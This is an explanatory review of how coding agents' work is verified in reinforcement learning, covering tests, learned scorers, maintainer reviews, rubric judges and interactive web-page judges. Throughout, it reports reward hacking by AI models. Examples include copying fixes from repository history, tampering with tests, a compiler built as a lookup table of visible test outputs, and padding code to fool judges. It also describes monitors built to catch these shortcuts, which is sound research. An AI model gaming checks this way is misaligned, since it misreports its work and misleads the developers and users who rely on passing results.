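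### Shortcuts that pass the tests

A policy can also earn a false positive by copying a repair from the project's later history, because the tests check only the final code. Other shortcuts include changing the tests or fitting the code to the few tests the policy can see.

The Qwen team reviewed how one of its models behaved on training tasks, where it passed 60% of the time. Rollouts that interfered with the tests or searched the repository's history passed less often. This suggests that sealing off the environment had removed most of the benefit of these methods, although a model may also use them more often on hard tasks. The model retrieved an existing solution in only 4.3% of rollouts, but 72.3% of those passed.

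During training, a model can come to use a shortcut with that kind of advantage in almost every rollout. When Snowflake trained a 9-billion-parameter model without removing the later history from the containers, the share of rollouts in which the model searched that history rose from about 5% to 99% within 200 steps. Evaluations can have the same weakness. In an audit of 60 attempts at SWE-bench Pro tasks, another model took a shortcut through the history or the network 19 times, which raised its score by 15 points.

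The Qwen team responded with a monitor that records the commands the policy runs, the files it opens and the network addresses it contacts throughout each rollout, and compares them with a list of high-risk patterns. If a rollout matches a pattern, the training algorithm penalises the tokens involved. Because a policy that has lost one shortcut may find another, a reviewing agent regularly examines recent rollouts, especially those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and adds any new recurring shortcut to the list.

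The team trained one model with the monitor and one without it. The percentages below are averages over SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro, and the last row is the sum of the two above it.

| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Used a flagged shortcut | 37.76 | 1.31 |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.57 | 0.56 |
| Passed without one | 40.22 | 60.53 |
| Passed in total | 68.79 | 61.09 |

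A developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the model trained without the monitor, because its total pass rate was almost 8 points higher. But its rate of clean passes was 20 points lower. The team's training curves show that clean passes fell sharply late in the run without the monitor, while test results stayed high.

The size of the improvement is less certain, because the monitor used in training also classified which passes were clean. A shortcut missing from its list would count as an honest solution both during training and in the final measurement, so the rise in clean passes is an upper estimate of the rise in honest ones. An audit by people who did not help design the monitor would be stronger evidence.

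Synthetic tasks made by deleting a feature can also leak the solution, because the deletion tends to leave traces. Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 found increasingly sophisticated ways around its tasks as it improved. In one case, it recovered the signature of a deleted function (its name and inputs) from a cache left by a type-checking tool. In another, it reconstructed the interface of an outside library from compiled code. Cursor discovered both with monitoring agents but doesn't report how often such workarounds occurred. Before training, Ye and colleagues have an agent search each environment for anything that gives away the solution, and they discard the task if a reviewer confirms the leak.

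Sometimes the software around the policy causes the false positive. A coding agent's tool calls have to follow a fixed format, and the program that carries them out often repairs a malformed call or replies with a hint. If the rollout later passes its tests, training reinforces the malformed call too. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on 160 tasks that it could already sometimes solve. With a public training recipe that allowed such repairs, the pass rate rose to about 70%, then collapsed by the 11th round. When they ended a rollout with zero reward at its first invalid call, the pass rate did not collapse until round 42. When they also checked the raw text of each call before the program could repair it, there was no collapse.

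Even honest work can exploit the gaps between tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests combined the same features without adding requirements. For a database, separate visible tests covered joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and a hidden test might use all three in a single query.

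The agents passed nearly all the visible tests on most tasks, but their hidden scores varied widely. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps between visible and hidden scores. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. The relationship is loose, with an R² of 0.21, because some small tasks involve difficult interactions between features and some large ones split easily into separate parts. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them.

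The most extreme case was a C compiler that only looked up answers in a 2,900-line table, which the agent had filled in advance with the correct output for each visible test. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests.

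Deliberate tricks of this kind were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces failed when a user needed them together. For this reason, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, although much of it looks more like unfinished engineering. A reward based on the visible tests gives full marks to both the tricks and the unfinished code.

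Adding tests that combine features cut the gap for the database from 35 points to 9 but widened the gap for the C compiler by 25 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that more tests help when an agent could do the work but has no incentive to, and can backfire when the work is too hard for it. *SpecBench* evaluates finished models and does not train them, so it cannot show how a policy would change under these rewards. Like training, though, the search procedure repeatedly favours whatever scores higher on the tests.

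### Scorers that predict the test result

Some researchers train reward models to predict whether code is correct instead of whether people like it. Without running the code, these models can judge tasks that have no tests, and they give a graded score where tests give only a pass or a fail. DeepSeek used such a model in 2024 and had abandoned the approach for R1 by January 2025, but more recent results are better.

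In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer for coding agents. It takes in an entire rollout and outputs "yes" or "no" for whether the agent resolved the issue. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They trained it on rollouts from several models, labeled using fail-to-pass tests. A scorer with a 32,000-token context could process only 12.5% of the rollouts in full, while a 128,000-token context was enough for more than 99%.

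For reinforcement learning, Shum and colleagues added this score to the test result:

- a rollout that passes earns 1 + score
- a rollout that finishes but fails earns 0 + score
- an unfinished rollout earns −0.5 + score

Since the score lies between 0 and 1, a rollout that passes never earns less than one that fails. The score mainly separates rollouts with the same test result. If all the attempts at the calendar bug pass, the tests can't distinguish them, but scores of 0.9 and 0.6 still rank one attempt above another. The model solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified when trained with the combined reward and 51.8% when trained on tests alone. Results on four other benchmarks followed the same pattern.

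| Benchmark | Tests and SWE-RM | Tests alone | SWE-RM alone | Poorly calibrated scorer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Live (Lite) | 22.4 | 20.0 | 20.4 | 12.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 35.7 | 33.3 | 33.0 | 21.0 |
| Multi-SWE-bench Mini | 20.0 | 18.5 | 18.8 | 10.0 |
| Terminal-Bench | 32.5 | 30.0 | 31.3 | 15.0 |

SWE-RM alone did about as well as tests on these benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, it led to faster progress at first but weaker results later, probably because some of its scores were wrong.

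The last column shows how badly a scorer can fail. A scorer is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the rollouts it scores at 0.9 are correct. Shum and colleagues compared two early scorers that improved results by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points, when used to choose the best of several finished rollouts. When used as rewards in training, one led to steady improvement and the other to a collapse. Choosing the best rollout depends only on which one scores highest, whereas reinforcement learning uses the score of every rollout. A developer who tests a scorer only by having it choose the best rollout could therefore miss a fault that matters in training.

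Hu and Chong (2026) report detailed error rates in *SWE-CRITIX* for a scorer that also explains its verdict in words. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 rollouts with explanations by a stronger model. They then used reinforcement learning on more than 100,000 others, with a reward of +1 when the verdict agreed with the test result and −1 when it did not. On 43,445 rollouts from unseen tasks, accuracy rose from 57% before training to 66% after fine-tuning and 78% after reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model was no more accurate than a scorer that always answered "yes" would have been, because 66% of those rollouts had passed their tests.

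The final model correctly classified 85% of the successful rollouts and 64% of the failed ones, so a is 0.36 and b is 0.15 in the formula. This leaves 1 − 0.36 − 0.15 = 0.49, about half of the signal that the tests would give. That loss would be tolerable if the errors were random, but a language model's errors probably depend on what a rollout looks like, and a policy could learn to write the kind of rollout that the scorer wrongly accepts. Hu and Chong leave using the model as a reward to future work.

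Plesner and colleagues tried replacing test runs with language models on their short Python problems. Each model read the program and the tests and predicted which tests would pass. The best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter model and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 90.0% with real tests. The two language-model figures come from single runs.

In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for replacing tests. They trained a model on 24,000 programming problems with carefully verified tests and kept the programs it wrote during training. They then paired programs that passed every test with programs that failed at least one, and trained a reward model on the pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward model's scores have no natural zero, so Zhu and colleagues converted them to positive numbers and gave code with invalid syntax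 a reward of 0, so that it always scores below valid code.

Using this reward model instead of the tests raised the average score on four benchmarks from 37.01 to 38.56 for an 8-billion-parameter model, and from 39.12 to 43.35 for a 14-billion-parameter model. Two older reward models, including the one Zeng and colleagues trained for *ACECODER*, did worse than the tests in the same experiment. Zhu and colleagues attribute the improvement to better training pairs and to graded scores, which give the policy more to learn from than a pass or a fail.

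The reward model also let them train on problems without tests. They had a language model write 20,000 new problems and trained the 8-billion-parameter model on these together with the original 24,000. Its average rose to 39.60, 14.64 points above the untrained model. Training on the original 24,000 alone had already brought the average to 38.56, so the new problems added about one point.

These scorers reduce the need to run tests during training, but all three were themselves trained on test results. To measure how much the quality of those tests matters, Zhu and colleagues trained a second reward model on programs that had passed or failed weaker, automatically generated tests. They then used each reward model to train the same 8-billion-parameter model on a third set of problems. The trained model scored 15.95 on Codeforces problems with the reward model from verified tests, 11.58 with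 the one from weaker tests, and 13.19 when the reward came from running the third set's own tests. A learned scorer can therefore do better than mediocre tests if it was trained on results from good tests, and worse if it was not.

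## What passing the tests does not show

Tests, and scorers trained on their results, estimate whether code works. The maintainers of a software project decide which changes to accept and also have to work with the code afterwards, and they reject many changes that pass the tests.

### Maintainers' verdicts on code that passes

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared test results with maintainers' reviews of the same code. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 changes written by five models, the newest from September 2025. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a change. METR asked them to review as they normally would, except that they could not run the projects' automatic checks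 and were to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the models to write any.

Maintainers can disagree about the same change, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. Because they accepted only 68% of these, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its changes accepted therefore scores 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, compared with 34.9 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

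Some rejected changes passed the tests even though they did not fix the issue or broke other code. Better tests could have caught these. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's standards. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many changes went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Test results clearly improved as a result, but the share of changes that maintainers would accept barely rose.

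The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes that had already been merged. If all of those changes deserved acceptance, the maintainers wrongly rejected 32% of them, which matters to anyone who wants to use such verdicts as a reward. Part of that error comes from the artificial setting, with old issues and no automatic checks. The disagreement was also mostly about finishing touches, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to an acceptable one. When METR applied this milder standard to the models' changes too, the models' scores were still only about half of their test scores.

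METR does not interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. The gap also seemed to be widening by 9.6 points a year, but the estimate falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when it includes only models that led the field at release.

### Requests that leave more unsaid

SWE-bench tasks are small, so an agent has few chances to do something a reviewer would dislike. The human changes in METR's sample averaged about 17 lines. The median reference change is 7 to 10 lines in SWE-bench Verified and Multilingual, but 181 in CursorBench, which Cursor built from its engineers' own sessions. CursorBench's task descriptions are also shorter, with a median of 390 characters. The agent therefore gets about two characters of instruction per changed line, compared with more than a hundred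 in the public benchmarks, and has to make most of the remaining decisions itself.

In an example from the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, an engineer complains that a scoring job reports failure after three attempts although the second and third succeeded, points to some lines of code and asks the agent to look at the logs and fix it. The logs contain unrelated warnings. The actual cause is a build tool that mistranslates one declaration, so an error from the first attempt carries over into the later ones. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes a contrasting task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work. The task is to produce a faster version of a graph library, and the instructions list the features to leave out and state that the hidden check requires a speed-up of at least 5,000 times on graphs with 300 nodes.

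Cursor uses CursorBench to score agents on code quality, efficiency and behaviour during the session, as well as correctness. The benchmark is internal, so outsiders cannot inspect the tasks, and it reflects the habits of one company's engineers.

### How FrontierCode grades a change

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tried to turn a maintainer's decision into a repeatable measurement. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers of those projects wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. The agent receives a short description and the project's general guidelines on testing and style. The result depends on hidden tests and a rubric written by the maintainer.

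Some criteria are blockers, meaning the maintainer would refuse a change that failed any of them. A solution passes if it meets every blocker. Its score is the weighted total of the rubric items, or zero if it fails any blocker.

A simplified rubric for the calendar bug might have three blockers, and a change that fails any of them scores 0: the empty export works, older exports still work, and the change does not hide unrelated errors. Other items might add 2 points for a useful new test, 2 for reusing the project's own code for header rows, and 1 for following its naming rules. If change A passes the blockers and does the last two but lacks a test, it scores (2 + 1) / 5 = 60%. Change B catches every error, which hides unrelated ones, so it scores 0 even though it received the same test reward as A. Developers can also use this kind of score as a training reward.

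Strict tests would reject some good solutions because of a function's name or the wording of an error. According to The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026), a language model therefore adapts the test environment to the names the agent chose, and the tests then run as usual. Separate scope checks cover which files the agent changed, how much it changed, and whether the edits relate to the task.

Lu and colleagues report a false-positive rate 81% lower than that of SWE-bench Pro, but this is Cognition's own estimate. The Context objects that the choice of blockers and weights still depends on each maintainer's judgment. Revisions can also change scores so much that results from different versions are not comparable, even for the same model. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks in June 2026. In July, *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reported a score of 46.5% for the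 same model on the corresponding set in version 1.1.

Version 2.0, from October 27, 2026, has 43% more blockers and asks for larger changes. It puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, which covers requirements an agent should work out for itself. If a user reports a bug in one part of the code and a sibling part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both. A test could easily check this, but only once somebody had thought of the case. Human acceptance also leaves some faults undetected. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because audits kept finding edge cases that the merged code had missed.

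### Scores on FrontierCode and on tests

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, on FrontierCode 2.0 at its release. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) also reports results for the three models below on benchmarks scored only by automated checks.

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8 | 53.3 | 74.1 | 89.9 | 57.9 |
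| SWE-2 | 23.9 | 50.0 | 73.0 | 92.8 | 27.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7 | 44.2 | 68.5 | 88.3 | 21.5 |

SWE-2, Cognition's own model, beats GPT-6 Astra by almost 3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but trails it by almost 19 on FrontierCode 2.0. The older models in the July comparison by Pan and colleagues show a similar pattern. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 scored 76.8% and 74.5% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which uses tests alone, but 43.0% and 24.5% on FrontierCode 1.1. Models with similar test scores can evidently differ widely on a stricter standard.

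Much of the spread between the three models on FrontierCode may come from its harder tasks rather than from code quality. Terminal-Bench 4, in the last column of the table, has no rubric for style or scope, yet the same models' scores are even further apart on it. METR's comparison is better evidence of a gap in quality, because the test results and the maintainers' judgments are for the same code. Counting the FrontierCode solutions that pass every hidden test and lose points only on other criteria would help separate the two explanations.

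Cognition also sells a coding agent and trains some of the models it ranks. Its own model, SWE-2, nevertheless lost 26.1 points between versions 1.1 and 2.0, more than any of the other seven models in Cognition's comparison except Kimi K3, from which Cognition trained SWE-2. Development may have targeted the older version, but the larger tasks may also just be harder for both models. With public projects, there is also a risk that models look up the answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that version 1.1 gives zero to runs that consulted a source containing the solution.

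### What people prefer when they choose

Maintainers are a small and demanding group. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-IF*, first released as *Vibe Checker*, studied the preferences of a much larger public. They started from the more than 800 rules of a Python linter, a program that checks code against style conventions, and derived 30 instructions that a program can verify, such as limits on line length and on the number of branches in a function. A language model attached five suitable instructions to each of 1,140 practical programming tasks and 1,055 contest problems, and the researchers ran 31 models on them.

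Claude 4 Opus, the best model, followed all five instructions on 46.75% of the practical tasks when they came in one prompt, and it followed a single instruction 88.8% of the time. If it followed each of the five independently at that rate, it would follow all of them about 55% of the time, so the instructions seem to interfere with each other. They also reduced correctness, although none was meant to change what the program does. On the practical tasks, five instructions in one prompt lowered the average success rate by 5.8% of its original value, which would take a model from 50% to about 47%. When the instructions came one at a time as requests for edits, the relative drop was 9.3%.

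To compare these measures with people's choices, Zhong and colleagues used LMArena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. More than 800,000 votes on coding questions give each model a rating. The researchers correlated the ratings with a mixed score:

mixed score = α × instruction following + (1 − α) × correctness

On the practical tasks, the linear correlation was highest at α = 0.4 and the rank correlation at α = 0.7. Instruction following alone predicted the rank order better than correctness alone, by more than 0.1. On contest problems, correctness was the better single predictor.

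The best mixture was bound to do at least as well as either measure alone, because α could be 0 or 1, so only the size of its lead is evidence. The researchers describe that lead as clear. The larger weakness is that the correlation is across whole models, so it does not show that a person who sees two answers picks the one that obeys more style rules. The voters had not asked for these particular rules, and models that follow instructions carefully may also be better in other ways that voters notice.

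METR expects that better prompting could remove many of the faults its maintainers found. AI Beat (2026) argues instead that agents trained to pass tests will not learn restraint about scope or care for quality unless the training reward includes them. Prompting surely helps, but the models in *SWE-IF* often broke explicit instructions, and the agents in FrontierCode were given the project's guidelines. These results make it less likely that a longer prompt would be enough, though neither proves that the reward is at fault.

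### Security

Functional tests mostly use inputs an ordinary user would enter, so they can miss security holes that an attacker would find by trying unusual ones. Suppose the calendar program names each exported file after the calendar's title. A title containing "../", which means "go up one folder", could make the program overwrite a file somewhere else. Both changes to the export code could leave that hole open and still pass every test, because no test uses such a title.

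Reviewers miss these faults too. While Cognition was preparing FrontierCode 2.0, which includes security patches among its tasks, an auditing agent found a vulnerability in code that a project had already merged. Cognition's staff confirmed it and told the maintainers. One case does not show how common such faults are in agents' code. Measuring that requires running functional tests and attacks on the same solutions and counting those that pass the tests and withstand the attacks, because code that does nothing is also hard to attack.

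### What a program can check

A program can measure part of most of these qualities, and speed is the easiest. SWE-1.7 averaged 127 steps per task on FrontierCode 1.1, and users complained that it explored too much on simple requests. Cognition reports that SWE-2, at medium effort, took 53 steps and scored higher. A program can count steps, but someone still has to decide how many steps a task should take. The other qualities also have a part that a program can measure and a part that someone has to judge.

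| Quality | What a program can check | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Line length, branches per function, format of the documentation | Whether names and structure make the code easy to follow |
| Scope of the change | Number of files and lines changed | Whether the task required each edit |
| Fit with the codebase | Linter rules, build errors, forbidden libraries | Whether the change reuses the right existing code and sits in the right place |
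| Explanation | Whether the tests that the message mentions appear in the record of commands | Whether the message gives the user what they need to decide |
| Speed | Running time of the code; the agent's tokens, tool calls and steps | Whether extra effort was worthwhile on this task |
| Security | Known attacks and known unsafe patterns | Whether the design allows an attack that nobody has listed |

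## Reward models and rubric judges for quality and communication

A program can count the branches in a function, but whether the function is easy to follow is a matter of judgment. Reinforcement learning requires that judgment as a number. Reward models and rubric judges can both provide it for far less than a maintainer's review costs, but a policy can learn to exploit either.

### A reward model for five qualities

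Zeng and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues trained code reward models on test results, so those models learned only to predict whether a program works. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) trained reward models to score five criteria: functional correctness, execution efficiency (running time), memory efficiency, readability and maintainability, and security. The models have between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters and cover eight programming languages.

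People rarely rate code for readability or security, so ready-made preference pairs for these criteria are scarce. Paul and colleagues therefore took many of their pairs from the history of public software projects. When a commit's only purpose is to make a file easier to read, for example, the old and new versions form a pair, and the new version counts as preferred. The researchers searched for commits that changed a single file and trained small classifiers to find those aimed at one of the five criteria. Several language models then removed commits that mixed purposes or had no clear intent. To make sure that people had approved the changes, the researchers kept only commits that a project had merged and not later reverted. Finally, a language model wrote a request for each pair, because a reward model scores code as an answer to a request.

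It matters that each commit has one purpose. If a commit renamed some variables and also fixed a crash, the pair would not show which change improved the file, and a model meant to learn readability could learn to recognise bug fixes instead.

The full collection has more than 350,000 pairs. Besides commits, the pairs come from programming contests, which supply faster and slower solutions to the same problem, and from model-written answers that the researchers inserted bugs into.

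Training has two stages. The first uses more than 110,000 general pairs, in ordinary language as well as code, to teach broad notions such as relevance and helpfulness. The second uses the code pairs. In both stages, Paul and colleagues add two terms to the Bradley–Terry loss. One keeps the model practised at predicting the preferred code token by token. The other is a penalty on the size of the scores:

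penalty = weight × (r(A) + r(B))²

Without a penalty on the squared sum of a pair's scores, 101.5 and 100.5 would be as good as 0.5 and −0.5, because only the difference counts. The squared sum is 40,804 for the first pair and 0 for the second, so the penalty keeps scores near zero during training. This makes them more stable, but a score of zero still doesn't mean the code is good enough to merge.

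A single model can score all five criteria because the instructions specify which ones to use. About 65% of the training examples name one criterion, 20% list all five, and 15% name none. A developer can therefore request a readability score and a security score for the same code.

The table below shows how often several reward models gave the preferred version the higher score. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Athene has the best average of the existing general-purpose reward models in the comparison. The last two columns show the models by Zhu and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues.

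| Criterion | Themis, 32B | Themis, 8B | Athene, 70B | CodeScaler, 8B | ACECODER, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | 94.27 | 91.75 | 87.69 | 87.42 | 82.48 |
| Execution efficiency | 84.95 | 83.65 | 67.07 | 61.27 | 55.54 |
| Memory efficiency | 95.16 | 92.04 | 77.16 | 72.32 | 60.55 |
| Readability and maintainability | 87.59 | 86.06 | 75.45 | 73.45 | 59.44 |
| Security | 94.55 | 93.34 | 78.30 | 73.26 | 57.62 |

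Learning to recognise correct code helps with most of the other criteria, but it doesn't replace training on them. When Paul and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model only on correctness pairs, its accuracy was 75.58% on security and 70.11% on memory efficiency, but 62.34% on readability and 58.76% on execution efficiency. Training only on readability pairs raised its readability accuracy to 71.11%, far below the 86.06% it reached with all the pairs, so training on some criteria improves accuracy on others.

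Of the benchmark's 1,499 readability pairs, 1,371 come from commits found in much the same way as the training data, although from other repositories and a later period. The readability score therefore mostly measures whether the model can identify which version of a file came after a clean-up. In reinforcement learning, however, the model would have to compare several complete solutions to the same task, and these may share little code.

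Training would also push a policy toward code that fools the scorer. To test for this, Paul and colleagues used pairs of correct and incorrect programs altered with tricks known to mislead judges. The largest Themis model chose the correct program in 81% to 83% of cases, depending on the programming language, and Athene did so in 52% to 54%. This is a large improvement, but the test covers only correctness, so it doesn't show how easily a policy could fake readability. The main experiments also use Themis to rank finished programs rather than to train a policy. Good ranking may not carry over to training, since Shum and colleagues found that their two early scorers were equally good at choosing the best solution but produced opposite results in training.

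### From a checklist to a reward

A rubric judge gets its number from a checklist instead. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, worked on medical and scientific questions at the data company Scale AI. They had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question and label each by importance. A cheaper model then judged which criteria a response met, and the reward was the weighted share:

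reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a "pitfall", a mistake listed in the rubric, had a weight of 0.9.

Suppose a rubric for the message about the calendar bug has one criterion of each kind. The message should state the cause of the crash (essential), list the tests the agent ran (important), mention that an empty calendar now exports a header row (optional) and avoid describing checks that never took place (pitfall). The weights add up to 2.9. The message with change A gives the cause and the tests and makes no false claims, so it earns 2.6 / 2.9 = 0.90. The message with change B says only "Fixed". It meets only the pitfall criterion, because it doesn't describe any checks, and earns 0.9 / 2.9 = 0.31.

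The judge can also read the whole checklist and give a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall in the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, but a single rating doesn't show which criterion a response failed.

In one experiment, researchers trained policies on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and tested them on 1,000 others. The policy scored 23.9% when trained with a judge that simply rated each answer, 31.7% when the judge could compare the answer with a reference answer, and 35.9% when the judge had a rubric based on the reference answer. With rubrics that a model wrote without seeing a reference answer, the policy scored 32.0%, so about a third of the rubrics' advantage over simple ratings depended on the reference answer. In separate runs, a fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did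 worse than criteria written for each question. HealthBench answers are graded with rubrics, which may favour policies trained on rubrics, and none of these experiments involved code.

### Judging a web page from its code and from its behaviour

Rubric judges suit web pages because a page can load without errors and still look wrong. *The Verification Horizon* describes a static judge, which uses a page's source code and several screenshots to score each checklist item from 0 to 10. The Qwen team tested it on 671 tasks, using pages written by eight models. The checklists average 25.9 items. About 38% of the items concern what the page does, 19% concern its content, and the rest cover appearance, layout, ease of use and technical matters.

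The judge ranked the eight models much as people did. The reported rank correlations (a Kendall's τ of 0.714 with one judge model and 0.786 with another) correspond to putting 24 or 25 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order as people. But on individual pairs of pages, the judge agreed with people in only 34% to 41% of 15,698 comparisons, and the judge model whose ranking was closer to people's agreed less often. Ties may account for part of this low agreement, since random guessing would agree half the time if ties weren't allowed.

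Both results can hold because errors cancel out over many tasks. If a judge favoured the better model's page in only 55% of tasks, and its errors were independent, that model would still come out ahead over 671 tasks more than 99% of the time. But reinforcement learning with group comparisons depends on judging individual pages, which is harder than ranking models. It compares a few attempts at the same page by the same policy, and these are probably more alike than pages by different models. As with faulty tests, random mistakes mainly slow training, but if the judge consistently rewards the wrong thing, the policy can learn to produce it.

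The Qwen team found such a mistake with static judges. Policies trained against them raised their scores by writing more and more CSS and JavaScript, the code that controls a page's appearance and behaviour. The judge's instructions help explain why. According to them, only the code can show dynamic behaviour, because a screenshot can't show whether a menu opens. The judge therefore has to infer from the script whether the menu works, and a longer script seems to offer more evidence that it does.

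The team's other judge operates the page, in three steps:

1. A language model reads the task and a description of the page, and writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking, scrolling and filling in a form.
2. A program carries out the actions in a real browser and records the screen, changes to the page and any error messages.
3. A judge model scores frames from the recording against the checklist, together with the source code.

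The team chose a fixed list of actions because an agent that decides each click in turn costs more and can build one error on another. But a fixed list cannot adapt if the page behaves unexpectedly.

A static judge can see an export button in a screenshot and find a function for it in the code, but a recording shows whether clicking the button does anything. With this interactive judge as the reward, code length stayed stable during training and test scores were higher than with either of two static judges. The Qwen team attributes this to rewarding what the page does. Since the judge still reads the source code, a policy might still find a way to score well through code alone, but the judge also has a recording, in which extra lines that change nothing in the browser make no difference.

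Human ratings offer some support. The team generated four pages per task and fine-tuned a model on the ones the interactive judge preferred. The model's score on a human-graded benchmark rose from 78 to 84, but this is relative to the model before fine-tuning, so some of the gain could come from the additional training itself. The model also improved on QwenWebBench, but the interactive judge grades that benchmark.

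The interactive judge is also noisy. When it scored the same recordings of 300 tasks several times, a model's rating varied with a standard deviation of 8.5 to 11.4 points. The two models were about 40 points apart, a gap at which the better one wins about 56% of comparisons on the usual Elo scale. Over 300 tasks, the noise is small enough for the ratings to distinguish those models, but a single page's score must be much less certain.

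### An agent that grades whole repositories

When a coding agent builds an entire program from a description, checking it properly could take hundreds of tests, and each implementation has its own edge cases. *The Verification Horizon* therefore also tries an evaluator agent, which turns the description into a checklist, inspects and runs the code, and reports the share of items that pass and an overall score out of 10.

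The Qwen team compared the evaluator's scores with the results of existing test suites on 104 tasks, with up to four solutions each. At first the evaluator often judged code just by reading it. When it did write tests, they covered individual functions, so a repository that couldn't start might still score well. Sometimes it repaired the code before grading it, ran the solution's own tests, or argued that a failing test didn't matter. The team revised the instructions to address these faults one by one. After the first revision, the evaluator picked the solution that did best on the existing tests in 57.9% of tasks; after the fourth, it did so in 67.4%. A fifth revision added long lists of forbidden commands and further rules, and the figure fell to 59.6%. A more detailed rubric can evidently overload the model applying it.

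The best evaluator model, Claude Opus 4.7, reached 70.4%. But the solutions it scored 8 or higher, which the instructions define as passing quality, had an average test score of only 0.615. Much of a program can be broken even when this evaluator passes it.

The evaluator was still useful for selecting training data. A model fine-tuned on about 9,000 attempts that the evaluator scored 8 or higher reached 23.5 on the benchmark, compared with 21.6 for the same number of randomly chosen attempts. Training on all 19,050 attempts, with more training steps, gave 24.8. The Qwen team did not use the evaluator as a reward in reinforcement learning, because the team expects that to require a consistent ranking and a wide enough spread of scores. If a strict judge gives every attempt 3 out of 10, the policy learns nothing from the scores, even if they are all correct.

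The overall score is meant to reflect both the quality of the code and its function. However, the test suites used to check the evaluator measure only function, so the experiment does not show whether the evaluator can recognise a well-designed repository.

### When the judge is wrong and when the rubric is

The web-page judges failed because they could not see what the code did. Even a judge that applies a rubric perfectly will also reward the wrong thing if the rubric leaves out something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate these problems with two comparisons. To find the judge's errors, they compare the training judge with a panel of three stronger models using the same rubric. To find gaps in the rubric, they have the panel models compare answers, first with the rubric and then without it.

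They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one in others. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the weighted share that all three panel models rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

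With the weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the score of the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and later lost a quarter of its improvement, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise in exploitation under the weak judge.

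The judges made three kinds of mistakes in fairly equal numbers. They accepted part of a requirement as the whole, credited something the answer implied but never stated, or matched the general topic instead of the exact claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions. This is a reason to make "states the cause" and "lists the tests" separate criteria in a rubric for the calendar bug, so that a message that does only one cannot get credit for both.

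A stronger judge did not make up for gaps in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, panel models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the answers from before training on 78.4% when they did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness from 4.56 to 5.63 but lowered factual correctness from 4.85 to 4.00 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80.

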